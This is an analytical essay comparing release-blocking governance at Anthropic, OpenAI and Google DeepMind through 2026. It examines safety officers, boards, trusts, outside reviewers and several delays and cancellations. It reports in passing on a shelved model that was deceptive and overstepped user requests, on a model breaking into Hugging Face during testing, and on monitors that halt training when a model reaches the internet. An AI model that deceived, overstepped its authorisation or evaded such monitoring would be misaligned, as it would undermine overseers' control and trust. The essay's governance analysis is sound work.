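Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both of which involve what it calls "highly capable" models:

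- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

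The two promises leave a large gap, because neither applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That is also when a safety officer would be under the most pressure to approve a release.

Both promises depend on who decides that a model is highly capable. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Anthropic defines that acceleration as a doubling of the normal rate of progress. Suppose that in a typical year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

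In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously while other sources of progress ran out, because the overall pace might stay the same. Someone more worried about automation could reasonably have decided the opposite.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the new policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish. If that part was the research threshold, the two promises to delay would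 now apply whenever their other conditions were met.

After the rewrite, the RSO can still refuse approval, and an April 2026 revision made clear that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought appropriate. But the RSO can no longer rely on a general rule against proceeding without adequate safeguards, and now has to argue that a model's risks outweigh its benefits. A chief executive can disagree with that argument in good faith.

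The new policy is stricter in one respect. Anthropic may find that AI risk across the industry is high, and argue that its own models add little to it because competitors are taking the same risks. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as approval from the chief executive and the RSO.

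### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic intends the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust receives the same Risk Reports as the board, along with regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers in April 2026. The Trust does not vote on ordinary releases.

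The Trust's greatest power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock that lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust could therefore elect directors who would back the RSO or dismiss the chief executive, but this would take far longer than a typical argument over a release.

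The directors also have a wider legal duty than those of an ordinary company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This partly answers the worry that a board could serve its shareholders perfectly and still approve a dangerous model, but a duty to balance interests doesn't oblige directors to block any particular model.

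The Trust's majority also depends on whether it fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats in early October. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. Each group therefore had three directors, and the company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split evenly on a dispute between the RSO and Dario Amodei, he would have decided it.

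Anthropic was then about to change its share structure. Under the S-1, a company owned by the seven founders receives one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic's stock rose on news of the training delay, so the new structure had presumably taken effect by then. If Kaplan is one of the seven, as seems likely, he helps control those votes alongside Amodei.

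The board can rewrite the policy after consulting the Trust, so it could take away the Trust's role in outside reviews without the Trust's agreement. The Trust's power to elect directors is harder to remove. According to loops, converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the agreement that governs the Trust is not public, and loops suspects that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

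The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He also thought the Trust looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. If he is right, the founders can't remove this check alone, but everyone whose support they need works for them.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

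When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for the first time. They include filters that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on who may bypass those filters, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic added them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to require them, though it had not established that it was.

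The policy at the time gave such decisions to the chief executive and the RSO, so Kaplan presumably approved this one. Anthropic announced it as a company decision. The rules alone do not show whether Kaplan pressed for the stricter protections or simply agreed to them.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal the model. Anthropic reasoned that weapons misuse would probably involve many people getting past the filters, and that only a few employees would be capable of theft. That may well be correct, but the company still eased a requirement shortly before having to meet it, and the RSO's duties included proposing changes to the policy.

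The precaution took Anthropic some effort and probably irritated some customers, but the company still released the model. The case is good evidence that the older policy influenced the company's actions. It shows little about the RSO's power to block, since there is no sign that the RSO and the chief executive disagreed.

### The delay of November 2026

In the second case, Anthropic did stop. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of the announcement. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted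 it. He could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The release pause keeps new models from the public but does not prevent staff from using them, while the training delay postpones building a new model.

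Neither of the policy's promises to delay clearly required this pause. Amodei described leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which is not clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. He seems instead to have used the company's general freedom to pause. Two days after the S-1 appeared, Mowshowitz read it as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, it slowed down on its own, at least briefly.

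The paragraph on the training delay begins "We recently decided" and does not identify who made the decision. The RSO may have proposed the delay, approved it or learned of it afterwards. Amodei evidently supported it, since he announced it and would judge whether to extend it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the person managing the company restrained it himself. This is useful for safety, but it does not depend on anyone else having the power to restrain him.

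The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears to. One reader on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead an employee to speak out. Outsiders can't yet tell, because they don't know what Anthropic's computers would otherwise have been doing.

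In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards a legal framework for the whole industry, and hopes to formalise them over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can end the delay it chose. By contrast, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

### What outside reviewers add

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August 2026 Risk Report in several parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They called their review relatively lightweight and expected future reviews to have different terms.

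The review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small edits after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's policy promises reviewers more freedom in a full external review, where they can publish anything that is not confidential. But the policy requires a full review only if a highly capable model is involved and the public report omits important information.

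METR had much better access for its later work. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and desks, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of internal data, concluded that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Judgements like this determine which of a safety policy's rules apply, and Anthropic normally makes them by itself.

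METR could not publish everything it learned through its access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

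Before these reviews appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not restrain the company at all, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could take back any authority it held. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's policy bars individual reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, or family, romantic or household ties to its employees, but it does not bar ordinary friendships.

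METR's finding about the early warning threshold weakens part of this criticism, because it was public and probably unwelcome to Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic hopes that reviewers' opinions will influence its employees and the public, but nothing in the policy obliges the company to act on them. METR can't block a release or a training run, and the RSO does not need its agreement to approve one.

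The reviews also come late. Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report before outside reviewers in a full review receive it. The reviewers get it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. METR's judgement on the models of 15 July appeared in November, after Anthropic had been using them for months. The company has said it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and Trust consider a report.

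## Can OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or board safety committee stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot stop a release. Its members are staff who advise the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he can reject their advice. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop one, at least formally. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that the committee would have the power to halt releases.

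The two bodies look at much of the same evidence, but one works for management and the other oversees it.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Senior staff from several parts of the company | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Who appoints them | The chief executive or a person he designates | Presumably the Foundation's board |
| What it covers | Deployments that might reach a new capability threshold, including some internal ones | Safety and security in developing and deploying models |
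| Power over a release | Advisory role | Can require safeguards or halt the release |
| Who can overrule it | The chief executive or his designate | Presumably the Foundation's board |
| If it is silent | The chief executive can decide without it | The release goes ahead |

OpenAI can release a model without the consent of its Safety Advisory Group or its board safety committee. The committee can block a release, but only if its members learn of a problem and agree to act.

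### Who sits on the advisory group and what it reviews

OpenAI (2025) describes the SAG as "cross-functional", meaning its members come from different parts of the company. Under the current Preparedness Framework, "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the members and the chair. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them, so Altman could remove a member who objects often by letting the term end, much as the Reagan administration let Hyman Rickover's last extension at Naval Reactors lapse. The chair, a post that OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decisions for the group, so the group could recommend a release that the chair favoured even if most members opposed it.

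The group's review has up to four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities or a laboratory study.
3. For a model that has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains.
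4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes changes.

In the framework, OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can. Even when the group finds the safeguards inadequate, OpenAI expects it to suggest conditions or extra protections that would make a release acceptable. A member who thinks the company should not release the model under any conditions has no ready-made way to recommend that.

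The group settles some questions itself. It makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. These powers are useful because they affect which tests staff run and which safeguards they build, well before anyone proposes a release date. A chief executive could probably use the clause that gives leadership "all final decisions" to overrule the group on these questions, but he would have to do so early and on a technical matter.

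Besides public releases, the group's remit covers AI agents that only staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It can also cover a model still in development, but only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If OpenAI underestimates that risk, the group may not see the model until training has finished.

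The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other teams handle ordinary harms to users.

### What the chief executive can do with the advice

Altman or his designate can accept a recommendation, reject it or decide without one. The framework makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks", so the person who wants to release a model can also decide that the remaining danger is tolerable.

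This conflicts somewhat with another part of the framework. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. If the SAG finds that they don't, a chief executive who releases the model anyway must either conclude that the SAG is wrong or break the promise. The framework sets no number or fixed test for sufficiency, so it is fairly easy to conclude that the SAG is wrong.

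Overruling the group would leave a record, though. OpenAI says it documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. They can also report possible violations of the framework. Leadership would therefore find it hard to hide an open overruling from interested staff. But no clause requires leadership to tell the board's SSC that it has rejected the group's advice, so the committee has to ask, whereas the director of Naval Reactors routinely hears engineers' dissents.

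The group's influence also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, whose job is to forecast and measure dangerous capabilities, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the team has lost people or standing, the SAG would keep its formal rights but would probably have weaker evidence to use in a disagreement with Altman.

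### How the framework has changed since 2023

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published as a beta in December 2023, already included the Safety Advisory Group. The group was only advisory then too, and the chief executive made the decisions by default. But the framework's rules were firmer. OpenAI scored each model's risk, after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy a model only if the score was medium or below, and continue developing one only if the score was high or below.

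The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and replaced the score with a judgement about whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI explained that rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed way to measure their effect. This makes sense, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens scores badly on a biology test but still has the knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusals can obtain it. But the old rule let an objector point to a score and say that the framework forbade the release, whereas an objector now has to convince others that the safeguards are inadequate.

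OpenAI made several smaller changes at the same time:

- It moved persuasion, such as the use of AI in political manipulation, out of the framework and into its other policies.
- It gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring to test its safeguards continuously.
- It added AI that speeds up AI research as a separate category.
- It changed how information reaches the board. The 2023 version promised the board appropriate documents without its having to ask. The 2025 version promises the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports.

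The last change could matter in a dispute, because a committee can only demand a report if it suspects there is something to report.

OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, but it had also added a second document that May. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage as a severe harm, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation and humans losing control of a model. Under this second framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

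The new document does not make the SAG more powerful. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on deployment, and that framework gives the chief executive the final say. The SAG is one of several bodies and officials that can propose changes to the new document. The company's lawyers oversee the changes, and OpenAI presents the important ones to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval.

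In August 2026 OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which goes through the usual process. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the SAG's role over the group's objection, unless the board intervenes.

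### If a competitor releases a risky model

Since April 2025 the framework has let OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release would raise the level of danger in the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened, and then meet three conditions:

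- It judges that lowering the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The conditions are sensible, and the public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI's minimum standard would then depend on its worst competitor. OpenAI could promise to be better than a developer with almost no safeguards and still have very few. Overall risk is also hard to judge, since two badly protected models give an attacker two chances to find a weakness.

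The clause does not name anyone who must agree to the change, so this decision, like any other, presumably belongs to leadership. Anthropic is stricter on this point, since its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on such an argument.

Under the framework, the SAG should also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold when it assesses a model's safeguards. This is part of an ordinary review, and OpenAI does not have to acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI could therefore find weaker safeguards adequate because of a competitor's release without formally invoking the clause. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the SAG has ever reasoned this way about a particular model.

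### The first model at the Critical threshold

Astra tested the framework's strictest rule, which halts development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and the views of experts.

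OpenAI then paused some of its training and research. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, Axios reported. Many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were also on hold until the company met a tougher security standard. These delays were substantial, but they affected training and research, which a power to block releases would not cover.

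It is less clear that OpenAI followed the rule on Critical models as written. OpenAI said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It had not finished the update by 1 September, when it placed Astra at Critical and set out the safeguards the model required. Because the designation and the safeguards appeared together, OpenAI could argue that it never had a Critical model without a standard for protecting it. A stricter reader could answer that the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered everything. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later in September.

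Under the framework, the SAG's role was to assess the threshold and recommend safeguards, and leadership's was to make the decisions. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to reporters about the changes in August. That suggests management was in charge of the pauses, though he may well have been following the group's advice.

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop work at short notice. It now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But the Preparedness Framework doesn't give SAG members the right to stop unsafe work that a Naval Reactors monitor has at a shipyard, even if a member can persuade an engineer to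 stop it.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

If the SAG can't restrain the chief executive, only the board can. The board's authority faced its hardest test in November 2023, six months before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) existed.

On 17 November, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the formal right to do this because the nonprofit controlled the company, and neither its investors nor Microsoft, its largest backer, could vote on who ran it.

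Within a few days more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

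Fama and Jensen thought that boards always kept the power to hire and fire the top managers. OpenAI's board used that power to fire Altman and lost it in five days. Aghion and Tirole's explanation, a gap in information, accounts for part of this. The directors believed that Altman was withholding information from them, including about disputed safety approvals for features of GPT-4. But they failed because the company was worth little without its staff, who could all leave at once and had somewhere to go, not because Altman knew more about the company than they did.

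The crisis over Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about a safety body's power to block a release, because nobody was trying to stop a particular model. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

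Delaying one model by a month would also threaten employees far less than losing a chief executive they supported, and some might welcome the delay. So a board committee may be able to hold back a release even when the full board could not dismiss Altman. But if he refused to comply, the directors' final sanction would still be to dismiss him, and everyone involved would know that when the board did so in November 2023, he was reinstated within days.

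### How the board's safety committee gained its powers

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control highly capable AI, had left the company earlier that month, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike sharply criticized the company as he left.

The new committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was one of its leaders (Fortune, 2024). Other members included Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight. Its first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety practices over 90 days and then advise the full board, after which the company would announce which recommendations it had adopted (Carrier Management, 2024). A committee that includes the chief executive and his subordinates can be useful for working out policy, but it is badly placed to overrule him.

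In September 2024 OpenAI rebuilt the safety committee as an oversight committee of the board, and Altman and the staff members left it. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who had joined the board the month before. The other members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

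*Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (thevergetoday.pages.dev) quotes OpenAI as saying that the committee, together with the full board, would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would receive regular reports on models before and after release.

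This was a large increase in power, but the wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the rest of the board, and how independent the committee was. The 2025 Preparedness Framework suggests that the committee needs the rest of the board, since it lets the committee review decisions but says that "the Board may reverse" them. As thevergetoday.pages.dev pointed out, all four committee members also sat on the full board, which supervised the company's business as well as its safety.

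The SSC's four directors had other careers and relied mainly on briefings from the company leaders they oversaw. They could demand more information, and Kolter in particular has the expertise to know what to ask for. The director of Naval Reactors, by comparison, has two laboratories, a headquarters staff and inspectors at every shipyard. OpenAI's managers must therefore have a far larger information advantage over the committee than a shipyard has over the director.

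### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in which investors hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It also kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. They could have sued to stop the nonprofit from giving up assets or control. Instead, each spent more than a year examining the restructuring plan and negotiating changes, and both agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments about how the new structure would work.

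The terms that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published on 28 October 2025 kept the SSC as a committee of the Foundation and authorized it to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even if a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds, so managers can't answer an objection by showing that they followed the Preparedness Framework. This is the strongest power over a release that any OpenAI safety body has had, and the committee no longer shares it with the full board.

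Other terms support the committee:

- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors receive.
- When the company's directors consider safety and security, they may take only OpenAI's mission into account, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

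The second term is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who have to balance shareholders' interests against other interests. The last term is modest. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. The other SSC members and Altman served on both boards. A committee member who voted at the Foundation to halt a release could expect to face the commercial consequences at the company's next board meeting.

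The power refers to releases, so it does not clearly extend to stopping a training run or staff use of a model. The committee can also oversee the company's development practices, and its authority to require safeguards might cover internal testing like that in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. That reading would be easier to defend if the committee had relied on it before. OpenAI doesn't need the committee's consent to release a model, so a tied vote among four members would probably let the release go ahead.

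Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are best placed to enforce these commitments. If Altman released a model after the committee had told him not to, either could threaten to sue, and a court might take the written promise seriously. A customer or employee probably could not sue over it. An attorney general could not do much if the committee chose not to act, because OpenAI promised only that the committee would have the power to stop a release.

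Within OpenAI, the Foundation's board could enforce a halt by replacing the company's directors. It could presumably also weaken the committee by changing its members. Abolishing the committee or removing its power would break the commitments unless the attorneys general agreed to new ones. Under the Delaware terms, OpenAI must give Jennings advance notice of significant changes in governance, which gives her time to object but not a right of approval. The arrangement is harder to change than Anthropic's policy and much easier than the act of Congress that protects the director of Naval Reactors.

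A few days after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had put certain protections in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality may help the committee get frank answers from managers, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether the committee regularly forces changes or never does.

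### Who cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

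The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more willing to go beyond a user's request without checking first. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That makes the test results more worrying, because people who hand over a long task are not watching each step.

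The public record does not show whether management, the SAG or the SSC made the decision. Reuters' account of the Journal's story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, and the other reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, but that does not settle the question either.

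Management is the most likely answer. The framework gives leadership the decision on every release, and Jain, who explained this one, is a manager. Cancelling a product outright is also a more natural step for the people who plan the company's products than for a board committee whose stated role is to require safeguards. But at least three sequences of events would fit what OpenAI has said:

- Jain's staff reported the results, and Altman or his designate cancelled the release without needing persuasion.
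- The SAG recommended against releasing the model in that form, and leadership accepted the advice.
- The SSC halted the release or let managers know that it would, and they cancelled it first.

The SAG probably had some part in it. The framework requires the safeguards of any High or Critical model to withstand the model's own tendency to undermine them, including by deception. GPT-6 Astra was at Critical for cyberattacks, and an improved version presumably was too. If the group did recommend against release, the case would be a good example of a company following advisers who have no formal power. It would not show what happens when the chief executive disagrees with them, because there is no sign that he did.

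In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision, which he saw as evidence that the company took its duty to limit harm seriously. He also argued that a private company should not be the one deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The two points are consistent because the same managers could have decided the other way and, as far as outsiders know, would have broken no rule.

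The decision hurt OpenAI, but perhaps not much, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and its customers already had a new flagship model. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz covered in *AI #195*. Cancelling the release did not, by itself, prevent staff from using GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe for both internal use and public release, but the company is known to have stopped only the public release.

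## Who decides at Google DeepMind when a safety council objects?

Google DeepMind has two safety councils and a separate forum that approves model releases. Its main public documents do not identify who decides if a council objects and management wants to go ahead. Its safety framework requires some releases to wait until an "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but does not specify what that function is. A council may therefore be able to block a release, though no published rule clearly gives it that power. Executives at Google or its parent company, Alphabet, could probably overrule it.

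### The councils and the launch forum

Google has described five bodies that could be involved in a dispute over a model. Two have "AGI" in their names. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

| Body | Who runs it or belongs to it | Published role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams |
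| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Works with the RSC on extreme risks from future systems |
| Launch Review forum | Google's description gives no names | Approves model releases |
| Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council | A Google-level body, with no published list of members | Possible approver of plans for models near a threshold, under the February 2025 framework |
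| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks |

*Responsibility & Safety*, a page on Google DeepMind's website, describes the Responsibility and Safety Council's work with research and product teams as "advising and partnering", which sounds like an advisory role. But Google wrote in its December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that the council had also set targets for evaluations in areas such as child safety. Setting those targets gives the council some influence over a release long before anyone proposes a date.

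The Launch Review forum has the clearest power on paper. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes it as the Google DeepMind forum "which approves model releases", so it can presumably hold up a model. But if its members are mostly the managers responsible for shipping Gemini, that power is of little use to a safety council that objects.

The laboratory's website still listed the RSC and the AGI Safety Council in early September 2026, and there is no sign that Google has abolished either since. The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council probably still exist. The Compliance Council's status is less clear, because the current framework does not mention it.

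### From a threshold to a release

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. In April the company added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harm.

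A model that is getting good at hacking would go through these steps:

1. Before the model's first external release, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for particular threats. An alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, shows that the model or a successor may soon reach it.
2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.
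3. If it reaches the critical level, they build safeguards, try to get past them and estimate how much risk is left. They also write a safety case, which is an argument, open to checking, that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.
4. The "appropriate governance function" reviews the estimate and the safety case. External deployment can take place only after it finds the remaining risk acceptable.
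5. After release, staff watch for incidents and send any material change in the safety case back to the governance function.

At the fourth step, the governance function must approve the release, so the release waits if the function doesn't respond. This is firmer than OpenAI's wording, which lets the chief executive decide without hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. But Google DeepMind's framework doesn't make clear whether the governance function is a council, the Launch Review forum or one executive, and it doesn't require the approver to be independent of the people who built the model.

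The section on governance is a single paragraph, in which Google DeepMind writes that it has allocated responsibilities clearly at all levels and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews have "escalation procedures". Escalation implies that reviewers who object can take the dispute to someone more senior, and that their objection is not necessarily final. The paragraph does not identify who makes the final decision. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, frontierrisk judged the update an improvement overall but called this section "thin".

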